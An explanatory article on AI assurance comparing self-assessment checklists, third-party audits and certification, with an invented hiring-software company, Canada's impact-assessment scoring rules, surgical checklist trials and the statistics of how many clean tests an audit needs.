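# Third-party AI audits and certification compared with self-assessment checklists

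## What self-assessment, audit and certification mean

Organisations that build or use AI systems can show others in several ways that the systems work properly and that someone is managing the risks. The cheapest is self-assessment, in which an organisation evaluates its own system, often with a checklist, and no outsider checks the answers. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Certification adds a formal statement, issued by a third party, that a product, process or organisation has met specified requirements. All three aim to provide assurance, the justified confidence that an assessment gives to people who cannot check the facts themselves. Assurance as a service began in accounting and later spread to fields such as quality management and cyber security, according to RTAU's *The need for effective AI assurance*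 (2021), a post by the British government's advisers on data ethics. Much of the vocabulary was in use before it was applied to AI, and some of it does not fit AI well.

### The information problem

Sortwell, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants, and a hospital group is considering buying the software. Sortwell's engineers know which old applications they trained the model on, how often it ranked good candidates near the bottom, and which tests they skipped for lack of time. The hospital group knows the price and has seen a demonstration. The applicants know even less, and some may never learn that software ranked them. Sortwell also wants the sale, so it has a reason to put its best figures in the brochure.

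Economists call this an information asymmetry. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) divide the buyer's difficulty into choosing a good supplier and checking afterwards that the supplier keeps to the agreement. They also distinguish two kinds of hidden property. "Credence attributes" come to light only over many observations. A rejected applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether the software disfavours people like her, but someone with ten thousand rankings might. "Potemkin attributes" stay hidden from outsiders however long they watch, because the facts lie inside the company. For example, someone would need access to Sortwell to find out how thoroughly it tested the product before release.

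Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outside access. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) list commercial secrets, personal data and the danger of misuse, but add that these concerns can also lead a company to evade scrutiny. They propose giving an auditor privileged, secure access to the private material so that the auditor can report whether the developer's claims are accurate.

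Most of the founding proposals for AI audits and certification appeared within about eighteen months. In January 2020 Raji, Smart and colleagues, all but one of them at Google, proposed internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. A dedicated team of employees would examine a product before launch and could advise the company to abandon it. They argued that employees could see the training data and earlier versions of a model, while outsiders could usually only query the finished one, often after it had harmed people. That April Brundage and colleagues asked which statements by developers other people could test. They defined "verifiable claims" as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear", and called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. In 2021 *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman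 and colleagues, took financial auditing as its model. It proposed risk assessments before deployment, recorders like those in aircraft, and adherence to local law, with independent auditors applying rules that a system either meets or fails. Cihon and colleagues proposed certification as the remedy for unequal information, though of the seven programmes they reviewed, Malta's had yet to receive an application and Australia's was still a proposal. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, addressed third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies.

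### First, second and third parties

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), provides the standard definitions. It defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, whoever carries it out. Assessments are classified by the assessor's relation to the object. When Sortwell's own staff test the ranking software, the assessment is first-party. If the hospital group's analysts test it, the assessment is second-party, because the group has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

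Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, so Sortwell cannot turn a self-assessment into an audit by paying someone else to fill in the form. Everyday usage is looser. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would call a hired contractor's review "third party", while others would deny that it is external at all because of who pays. They cite the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a real seller of hiring software. HireVue was involved in the publication, and they describe the reporting of the result as conflicted.

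Sources classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC count those that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. Raji and colleagues give the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit. The label matters less than who chose the assessor, who pays, and who can stop the report from being published.

The word "audit" is also ambiguous. RTAU found that people use it for two quite different activities. A compliance audit, which developed from the checking of financial statements, compares an organisation's records and conduct against rules. A bias audit, which comes from research on discrimination, tests a system by feeding it inputs, such as two equally good CVs with names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and observing the outputs. The internal audit that Raji, Smart and colleagues designed is a self-assessment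 by the definitions above, however rigorous it is. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that internal audits are not independent and that acting on their findings depends on the organisation's goodwill.

### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

Every assurance statement, from a one-line declaration to a long audit report, rests on the same parts. Suppose Sortwell claims that its software treats men and women fairly. Nobody can test that until someone supplies criteria, the requirements against which to judge the evidence. One possible criterion is that among qualified applicants, no group may reach the shortlist at less than 90% of the rate of the most successful group. The evidence might be last year's records from three customers, in which the software shortlisted 300 of 1,000 qualified men and 270 of 1,000 qualified women. The rates are 30% and 27%, and

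27 ÷ 30 = 0.90,

so the conclusion is that Sortwell meets the requirement, just. Had the threshold been 95%, the same evidence would have produced the opposite conclusion. This is why the order of work matters: in the ISO/IEC definition of an audit, someone sets the requirements before the audit begins. A company that picks its threshold after seeing the numbers can pass almost anything.

Criteria can also leave out the question that matters most. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, in 2019, it found that the software could misidentify people of Asian or African American descent as much as 100 times as often as it did white men, as Raji and colleagues recount. The institute had left out this measurement even though it was independent,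 with no product to sell.

Engineers in safety-critical industries often add an explicit argument to connect the evidence with the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend building on these engineers' frameworks, such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence. For Sortwell, the argument would have to include the assumption that last year's three customers resemble the hospital group. If they were all software firms hiring programmers, the arithmetic above may be correct but of little use to someone hiring nurses.

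Sources disagree somewhat about what form an audit's conclusion should take. Falco and colleagues want every rule to be binary, compliant or non-compliant. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which collected public comments on AI accountability, was less sure. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) records one commenter's case for yes-or-no questions where auditors could face liability for false assurance, but accepts that without agreed standards an audit may have to weigh many factors. Auditors then need to disclose their scope and method so that readers can compare audits. NTIA's position seems right for much of AI at present, because the meaning of a pass depends on the rule applied, and for properties such as fairness there are several competing rules.

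### Certificates and accreditation

An audit is a process, and a certificate is a statement that a third party may issue at the end of one. An auditor can give Sortwell a long list of faults and issue no certificate. If there is a certificate, a buyer may never see the findings behind it, but can see its scope, which is what it covers. A certificate whose scope is Sortwell's customer-support department does not cover the ranking model. The issuing body uses repeated checks, known as surveillance, to decide whether the statement still holds, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

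When a company makes such a statement about itself, the correct term is "declaration", though many people say "self-certification". A buyer who reads "self-certified" in a brochure should take it to mean "declared". The International Accreditation Forum, then the world association for accreditation, objected to the term "self-certification" in a 2017 notice, *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing*. Cihon and colleagues, who use the term, judged self-certification highly feasible for AI systems but rated it low on how well the label matches the facts, because of the conflict of interest.

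An accreditation body assesses whether the certification body that audits Sortwell is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Sortwell may hold a certificate, but accreditation applies to the firm that issued it. RTAU mentions that security specialists sometimes also speak of accrediting a system. ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, so it does not issue certificates itself.

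Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. The IAF notice was stricter and counted a quality management system as certified only if an accredited body had issued the certificate. Without accreditation, a buyer has no independent confirmation that the certifier is competent.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described the quality of goods and services on the British AI assurance market as unclear, and found that no certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, specifies who may certify how companies manage AI. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the standard governs auditors' impartiality but does not grade their evidence, for instance by whether the company could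 have rewritten its own logs.

### Organisation, system and effects

An assessor can examine an organisation's procedures, a particular AI system, or the system's effects on people once it is in use. A good result for one does not establish a good result for the others, and treating them as interchangeable causes a fair amount of confusion about AI assurance.

Sortwell might have excellent procedures, with a named manager approving every release, staff logging complaints, and a committee reviewing risks each quarter. Version 4 of its software can still rank older applicants unfairly because the committee never considered age. A system can also pass every test because one careful engineer built it, even though the company has no procedures to rely on when she leaves.

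The gap between a system and its effects is harder to see. Raji and colleagues borrow a comparison from environmental studies, where a power plant can generate electricity reliably while its pollution does harm. Suppose the hospital group receives 600 applications for a post and its recruiters read only the top ten. A difference in scores that seems trivial to a tester looking at the whole ranking now decides whose application gets read, although the software is the same. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) distinguish impact audits, which examine the effects of a system's outputs, from audits of its source code or of the reasoning behind its decisions. They also warn that tests may not indicate how a system behaves in the real world. Good effects do not prove that a system is good either, because the shortlists at one hospital may look fair only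 because recruiters there ignore the software.

Companies can exploit the confusion between claims about a system and claims about the organisation behind it. The face-recognition firm Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil-liberties group's test method. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim, even if true, did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the firm had gathered its photographs of faces.

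An assessment can also cover more than one of these objects. NTIA's suggested audit questions include whether the system is fit for its actual setting, whether its data are of adequate quality, and whether the company has someone with enough power to review the system and no direct part in building or running it. A buyer reading such an audit needs to notice which object each answer is about.

### One product, three assessments

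Sortwell begins with a checklist of forty questions. Its product manager answers "yes" to the one about testing for bias and sends the completed form to the hospital group. The group learns that Sortwell has at least encountered the question, and it has a written answer to hold against the company if the answer proves false. If the manager has described the tests and attached the results, the group's analysts can start their review from those. The form alone cannot establish whether the answers are true. Sortwell's staff know the product better than any outsider will, but according to NTIA, entities evaluating themselves "may be more forgiving than external evaluators".

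Next Sortwell engages an independent audit firm, which adopts the 90% rule above and draws the records itself. The auditors confirm the figures for men and women. They then compare ages and find that the software shortlisted 30% of qualified applicants under fifty but only 21% of those over fifty, a ratio of 0.70. They record a nonconformity, a finding that Sortwell has not met a requirement. If Sortwell shares the full report, the hospital group learns a specific fact that no checklist gave it and that Sortwell might have preferred to leave out. The finding applies only to one version of the software, one set of records and one rule. The auditors had no criterion for whether highly ranked applicants become good nurses, so the report doesn't cover that question, though it may be the one the hospital group most needs answered. Critics have faulted HireVue, among other companies, for concentrating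 on fairness while giving less attention to harder matters such as whether the product works.

Sortwell fixes the age problem and applies for certification of its management system against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which Sortwell controls its work. A certification body audits those procedures and issues a certificate. The group learns from this that Sortwell has a method for finding risks and putting people in charge of them, and that an outsider has checked that the method is in use. This is useful because Sortwell's software will change several times during the contract. But the certificate is about the organisation, so the group cannot learn from it how version 5 ranks people.

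The hospital group could reasonably ask for all three, but it would still lack figures on its own applicants. To get them, it has to record who applied, whom the software ranked highly and whom the recruiters hired, starting on the first day of use.

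## How self-assessment checklists work and where they fail

AI checklists grew out of statements of principle. From about 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies declared that AI should be fair, transparent and accountable, but left developers to work out how. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) collected 121 laws, guidelines, software packages and other attempts to put such principles into practice. Six were checklists and 16 were algorithmic assessments.

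Self-assessment questionnaires with official backing can differ greatly in how their results are used. The European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI helps a team identify its own strengths and gaps. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment converts a department's answers into a score that determines which rules the department must follow.

### The European assessment list

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published a voluntary self-assessment checklist in July 2020. Its questions cover seven requirements from the group's earlier ethics guidelines: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental effects, and accountability. The checklist has no pass mark, and teams do not have to show their answers to anyone.

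One fairness question is whether the team considered how diverse and representative the people in its data are. Sortwell could truthfully answer yes after either a month of analysis or a five-minute conversation.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, credit the list with turning broad guidelines into something a team can measure itself against. But they object that most of its questions need only a yes or a no, that it gives developers few practical recommendations, and that it has no quantitative evaluation of principles such as fairness. The lack of numbers matters for a company like Sortwell, whose age problem came to light only when auditors counted shortlisted applicants. Zhou and Chen propose that developers build an explicit argument from users' requirements and supporting evidence, which experts or regulators then validate. Because this remedy relies partly on an outsider, it is no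 longer pure self-assessment.

### How Canada turns answers into duties

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to complete an assessment questionnaire before they start using software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as decisions on visas or benefits. A department fills in the questionnaire when design begins, repeats it before launch to check that the answers match the system it built, and publishes the final result. The government revised both the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

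The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, contains the current scoring rule. It has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. Of those points, 107 are for questions about data and the effects of decisions, and only 15 are for questions about the algorithm. Another 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover the steps a department has taken to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking data quality, keeping audit trails and providing a way to appeal.

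The risk points add up to the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise, the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

| Impact level | Score | Expert peer review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide |
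| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide |

The review requirements come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The rule about human decisions appears in the directive's 2023 text and in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the 2025 revision.

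### An example in which four points change the level

Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a benefit. Its answers about risk add up to 90 points:

90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is Level III.

Its answers about mitigation add up to 58 of 77 points, or 75%, so it gets no deduction. An official then goes back over the mitigation questions and decides that the team's plans for an audit trail and for data checks justify a few more favourable answers. These are worth four points. The mitigation score is now 62 of 77, or 81%, and the department can take the deduction:

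90 × 0.85 = 76.5
76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%, which is Level II.

The software has not changed and nobody has looked at the audit trail, but a human no longer has to make the final decision.

Because the deduction is all or nothing, it changes the level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary. Raw scores from 87 to 99 drop from Level III to Level II, whereas a raw score of 70 is at Level II with or without the deduction. The drop matters most for raw scores from 44 to 49. A system with 48 points starts at 28%, Level II, and the deduction takes it to 24%, Level I. Level I has no peer review, so generous answers about mitigation can remove the only routine outside check on whether those answers are true.

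The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records Level I for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance files, with a raw score of 30 on an older scale and "None" under peer review. The tool may well deserve this low level, but a reader of the form cannot verify that independently.

A second weakness in the instructions is that officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it makes the system appear less risky. If the department above did not know the answers to risk questions worth six of its 90 points, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any mitigation.

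### Where the answers go wrong

A vague question makes it easy to give a misleading answer without lying. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment opens with yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", and two conscientious officials could easily disagree about what "very high" means. The 2025 revision gave departments more room to explain effects and safeguards, but most questions are still closed. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the immigration department's published assessment of its visa-sorting system called for a long written explanation.

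Even a precise question does little good if nobody sees evidence for the answer. Canadian departments must be ready to produce documents, but someone has to request them. Where peer review applies, reviewers compare the answers with supporting documents and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. This is a real check, although under the guide, reviewers need not reproduce the system's outputs.

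Automation may make unsupported answers more common. Some compliance software now suggests answers to self-assessments and copies them into other frameworks with related questions. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026) examines the risk that this software will spread a human error across several assessments. It calculates an upper limit on the spread and proposes a way to measure it, but reports no measurements from real use.

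The person who fills in the form may also have a stake in the result. Under the Canadian directive, the official in charge of a programme is responsible for completing the assessment of its software, and usually wants the software to launch. A team can rerun the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as often as it likes, and the form stores no answers. Rerunning it can show the team which safeguards would help most, or which answers would produce the impact level it wants.

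The quality of a self-assessment also depends on who does it. IT departments often ran the early Canadian assessments, and officials told the World Privacy Forum, for its report *AI Governance on the Ground*, that mixed teams improve their quality. But a lawyer or privacy specialist on the team may still have little power over the launch date. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that they gave little guidance on handling power within an organisation. Peer reviewers are less involved in the project, but the department selects them, and paying an outsider also creates conflicts of interest.

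Canada does better than most at publishing its assessments. Departments had published 22 by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), an American non-profit research group, so anyone who knows one of those systems can dispute what its department wrote. The European list does not require publication, and results often go unpublished elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules and guidance in places with no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models). Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing risk require anyone to send the result to a named authority, and 65% expressly do not.

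A bad answer often has no consequence. An organization that fills in the European list carelessly gets a misleading picture of its own system but faces no other penalty. Canadian departments that break the directive can face any measure that the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, considers appropriate under the country's financial administration law, but someone must first discover the false answer. Departments can also decline a peer reviewer's recommendations if they give a reason, and the government encourages but does not require them to publish their response.

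Finally, a team can answer every question honestly and still miss a harm because the questions don't cover it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* criticizes both the Canadian and the Chinese assessments for covering a system's effects on society but including little about the technical choices that produce them. The methods that a tool recommends can also be faulty. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum published *Risky Analysis*, a review of 18 AI governance tools from around the world. More than a third mentioned, recommended or included methods that the Forum considered faulty, such as applying a numerical rule from American employment guidance in places and fields it wasn't designed for. The review examined the tools' contents but did not follow any system to see whether a faulty method had harmed anyone.

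### What the studies measured

There is plenty of criticism of AI checklists but much less evidence about their effects. The best-known study of practitioners is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020). They used interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist that people might actually use. The participants said that individuals took on fairness work by themselves, often without support from their employers. They thought a checklist could give those individuals a formal reason to raise a problem and ask for time to fix it, but they also feared that colleagues would reduce a complicated subject to ticking boxes.

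The resulting checklist covers a product from the first idea to its use after launch, and many of its items are prompts for discussion. Madaio and colleagues learned what practitioners wanted and worried about, but they did not compare products built with and without the checklist, so we can't tell from the study whether it made the software fairer.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) comes a little closer to testing these checklists. In a university course, 38 students took on roles such as product manager or machine-learning scientist, and each team completed one of three questionnaires for an imagined generative AI system: Canada's assessment, a version for American federal agencies, or Microsoft's template. The students' views before and after the exercise provided preliminary evidence that it changed how they saw the risks and AI experts' responsibility for dealing with them. The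 students also criticised the forms' format and content and doubted how well the exercise could identify future harms. They were probably more candid than a company's staff would be, because they had no product to sell or deadline to meet.

A company can vouch for itself with public promises as well as checklists. In July 2023 leading AI companies began to make voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping eight such commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

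These scores are easy to misread because a company could get a zero either for guarding its models carelessly or for guarding them well and publishing nothing about it. Another could score highly for a well-written policy that its engineers ignore. The study is good evidence that outsiders lacked the information to check many of the promises, which is a serious finding, but it did not establish how often companies broke them.

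### The surgical checklist

Medical researchers have tested checklists more rigorously, by counting deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, confirming details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of instruments.

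*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of a checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Manila. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

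In 2010, Ontario made surgical safety checklists effectively compulsory by requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

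One explanation is that many of the Ontario teams completed the form without having the conversation. The surgeon Lucian Leape made a similar argument in an editorial published with the study. The hospitals in the international trial had volunteered, and local leaders trained their staff and gave them feedback. Ontario's compliance figure was self-reported.

That explanation is plausible, but the two studies don't prove it. Both compared patients before and after checklists were introduced, without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed to the first result. Ontario's patients also started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement, and three months is a short time for habits to change. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of a fifth in the odds of death.

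The contrast suggests caution about completion rates for AI checklists. If every department or company has filled in its questionnaire, teams could be discussing what might go wrong, or they could have learnt which boxes to tick. AI teams also have fewer clear ways to check their work than surgical teams. A nurse can count the sponges and get an answer that everyone in the room accepts, but "have you considered representativeness?" has no equivalent count unless someone defines one. Surgeons also found out within 30 days how many patients had died, while none of the AI studies above had such a clear outcome.

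### The case for self-assessment

Industry groups made a reasonable case for self-assessment in their comments to NTIA. They pointed out that a company's own staff have the fullest access to its systems and can act on what they find. Some also argued that it was too early to require outside audits while the standards for them were still immature.

A company's own staff may know about problems that an outside auditor might not think to ask about, such as odd-looking data from one customer. They can also start much earlier. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* reports that Microsoft's internal standard requires an impact assessment of every AI system, with a review before development starts. At that stage, a team can drop a bad idea with little work lost. An auditor who arrives just before launch can find the same fault only after the company has spent its money and promised customers a release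 date.

Cost matters most to small organisations. Canada's questionnaire is free, and anyone may adapt it. The Canadian government estimates that a peer review may take one to three months, and the department must find qualified reviewers and often pay them. If every minor change to a low-risk system needed an outside examination, organisations would probably make fewer changes, including fewer useful ones, and the experts would have less time for systems that can do serious damage.

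The commenters were right to worry about false assurance, because an auditor without agreed criteria may produce a report that looks more authoritative than it is. But a company assessing itself has no better criteria, and it has a stronger reason to pick convenient ones. Immature standards are therefore a reason to develop better ones and treat audit results with caution in the meantime, but not a reason to believe a company's unverified answers.

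Self-assessment and outside review can also complement each other. According to Canada's guide, a well-completed assessment will often contain much of the information that a peer reviewer needs. It also gives staff a place to record their doubts. For a low-risk system whose mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, a self-assessment may be enough. It is a poor substitute for outside review when the people affected cannot see a mistake or cannot undo it.

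### How common self-assessment remains

Governments still rely heavily on self-assessment. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills as of 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and appear in both counts, but at least 60 provide for self-assessment and not for an independent third party.

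These are counts of provisions, so a widely used law and an obscure guideline count equally. They do not measure how many companies assess themselves or how well they do it. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Within those limits, the pattern is clear enough, and it holds for organisations that use AI models as well as those that build them.

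Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of them, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The EU provision requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but does not require a third party to take part. The EU's AI Act also lets providers of many high-risk AI systems rely on their own internal checks.

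Governments that call for independent evaluation have mostly borrowed the practice from older fields. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, advises financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, much as they would for other suppliers. Schwab and colleagues also found that most provisions name a type of test without giving the threshold or the conditions for failure. An outside auditor working under one of those provisions would have to decide what counts as a pass before starting.

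## The steps of a structured third-party audit

Someone has to define what the auditor is examining before the auditor can decide what counts as a pass. No procedure for auditing AI is generally accepted, but many proposals follow the order of steps used in financial auditing. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure they use at BABL AI, an American firm that sells audits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) sets rules for audits of very large online platforms and search engines, including the algorithms that recommend content.

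### Fixing the scope

The auditors start with the company's description of its system, its internal controls and any risks it already knows about. They use this information to write down what they will examine and what they will leave out. Under the Commission's rules, the auditor and the company sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit, names the people who may sign the report, and sets the dates and a procedure for disputes. The auditors attach the agreement to their report and disclose any later changes to its terms.

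Sortwell's product has one automated part that extracts qualifications from CVs and another that ranks the applicants. If the audit's scope covers only the ranking model, the auditors could test it thoroughly and never notice that the extraction part misreads foreign nursing diplomas. Lam and colleagues therefore require a company whose tool has several automated components to show that it has defined the tool appropriately. A company that wants an easy audit has a strong incentive to define the tool narrowly, because auditors won't find faults in components outside the scope.

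### Turning an aim into a criterion

The auditors next turn a law, a standard or a buyer's request into criteria they can check against evidence. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026), who co-wrote the BABL AI framework, recommends following ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. Brown notes that the standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Company accounts have established criteria that meet these requirements, but auditors of AI systems usually have to develop and justify their own.

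Suppose the hospital group's checklist asks, "Is the system fair?" An audit firm could rewrite the question like this:

| Part | Audit criterion |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 shortlists qualified applicants from different groups at similar rates |
| Measure | Each group's shortlisting rate divided by the rate of the most successful group, among applicants who meet the post's written requirements |
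| Threshold | 0.90 for every comparison by sex, ethnic group and age (under and over fifty) |
| Required evidence | The past year's rankings from three customers, which the auditors extract themselves; each customer's settings; group data that applicants supplied; a 95% confidence interval for each ratio |
| Pass rule | Pass if every ratio is at least 0.90 and every interval stays above 0.80. Fail if any ratio is below 0.90. Otherwise, reach no conclusion until there are more records |

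The age limit on the data, the disclosure of settings and the measure of uncertainty are adapted from Lam and colleagues' detailed criteria. The requirement that applicants supply their own group data addresses a problem that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found when it audited makers of hiring software. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), several makers guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and the guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively.

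The pass rule can change the result. Under the 90% rule alone, Sortwell passed the comparison between men and women with a ratio of exactly 0.90. But with 1,000 qualified applicants in each group, the confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.03, so the auditors cannot reach a conclusion under the new rule. With the same rates and about 1,400 qualified applicants in each group, Sortwell would pass this comparison, but it would still fail on age, where the ratio was 0.70.

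This criterion is precise, but it leaves out disability and accepts each post's written requirements, even if those are unfair. Under the Commission's rules, auditors make these choices before they start testing. They also set a "materiality threshold", the size of error or deviation that would affect their conclusions.

### Documents and interviews

The company now hands over its policies, design documents and test results. The auditors read them, ask for whatever is missing, interview staff and form a provisional opinion on each criterion. Lam and colleagues then verify the evidence, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff rerun a calculation. By the end of this step, the auditors should have evidence for each criterion and a list of remaining doubts.

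This step fails when auditors accept a document as proof of what a company does. One company that the ICO audited stated in its privacy information that it kept candidates' profiles for one year. The auditors found that the year restarted whenever the company updated a profile, so it was keeping most of its database indefinitely. The company could have answered yes to a checklist question about whether it had a retention period, and attached the policy.

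Under the Commission's rules, auditors who have reasonable doubts about what a company has told them must adapt their methods to get the evidence they need, and must carry out tests.

### Testing the system

For the testing step, the auditors need a test plan and either the system or records of what it did. Their level of access limits which tests they can run. They should record how many cases they tried, where the cases came from and how many failed.

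Auditors can run the tests themselves or check tests that the company has run. In Lam and colleagues' procedure, auditors check the company's tests, partly because auditors who run the tests may struggle to judge their own work impartially. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. For a buyer who doubts the company's honesty, that advantage seems more important. Auditors who rely on the company's tests should at least repeat some of them.

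A badly chosen sample can invalidate the results of either approach. If Sortwell selects the records, it can favor customers whose shortlists look good. The Commission therefore requires auditors to choose the sample and its size without interference from the company, and to justify both in the report.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Brown lists the number of test runs an auditor needs among the questions that the profession has not settled. For one simple kind of claim, however, statistics gives a minimum. Suppose Sortwell claims that its software puts a fully qualified applicant at the bottom of the list less than once in 1,000 applications. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the auditors find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the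 time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. For a post with 600 applicants, that still allows for six misplaced people. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the auditors need 2,995 tests without a failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports the same number. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the auditors need roughly 4,700 tests with no second failure.

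Many published safety tests are too small to show that a model's harmful answers are very rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from AI models. The largest set has 2,100 prompts. Another, StrongREJECT, has 313, and a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none in all 313. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to support a claim that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 prompts.

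The calculation assumes the test cases are a random sample of real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that existing test cases often have a different distribution. Suppose the auditors run 3,000 tests without a failure, all on applications from programmers, none of whom has a foreign nursing diploma. Sortwell's software misreads one such diploma in twenty, and 30% of the hospital group's applicants have one. The real failure rate at the hospital group is 1.5%, or nine applicants out of 600, although the tests seemed to show a rate below 0.1%.

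The tests must also be independent. If the auditors make 3,000 versions of 100 CVs by changing trivial details, they have learned about little more than 100 applicants, and the bound for 100 tests is 3%.

This reasoning is even weaker when users search for failures. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. People who learn from their failed attempts usually do better. They can also share what works. If one applicant discovers that hidden keywords raise a score, thousands may be using the trick a week later, and last year's failure rate would be a poor guide to this year's.

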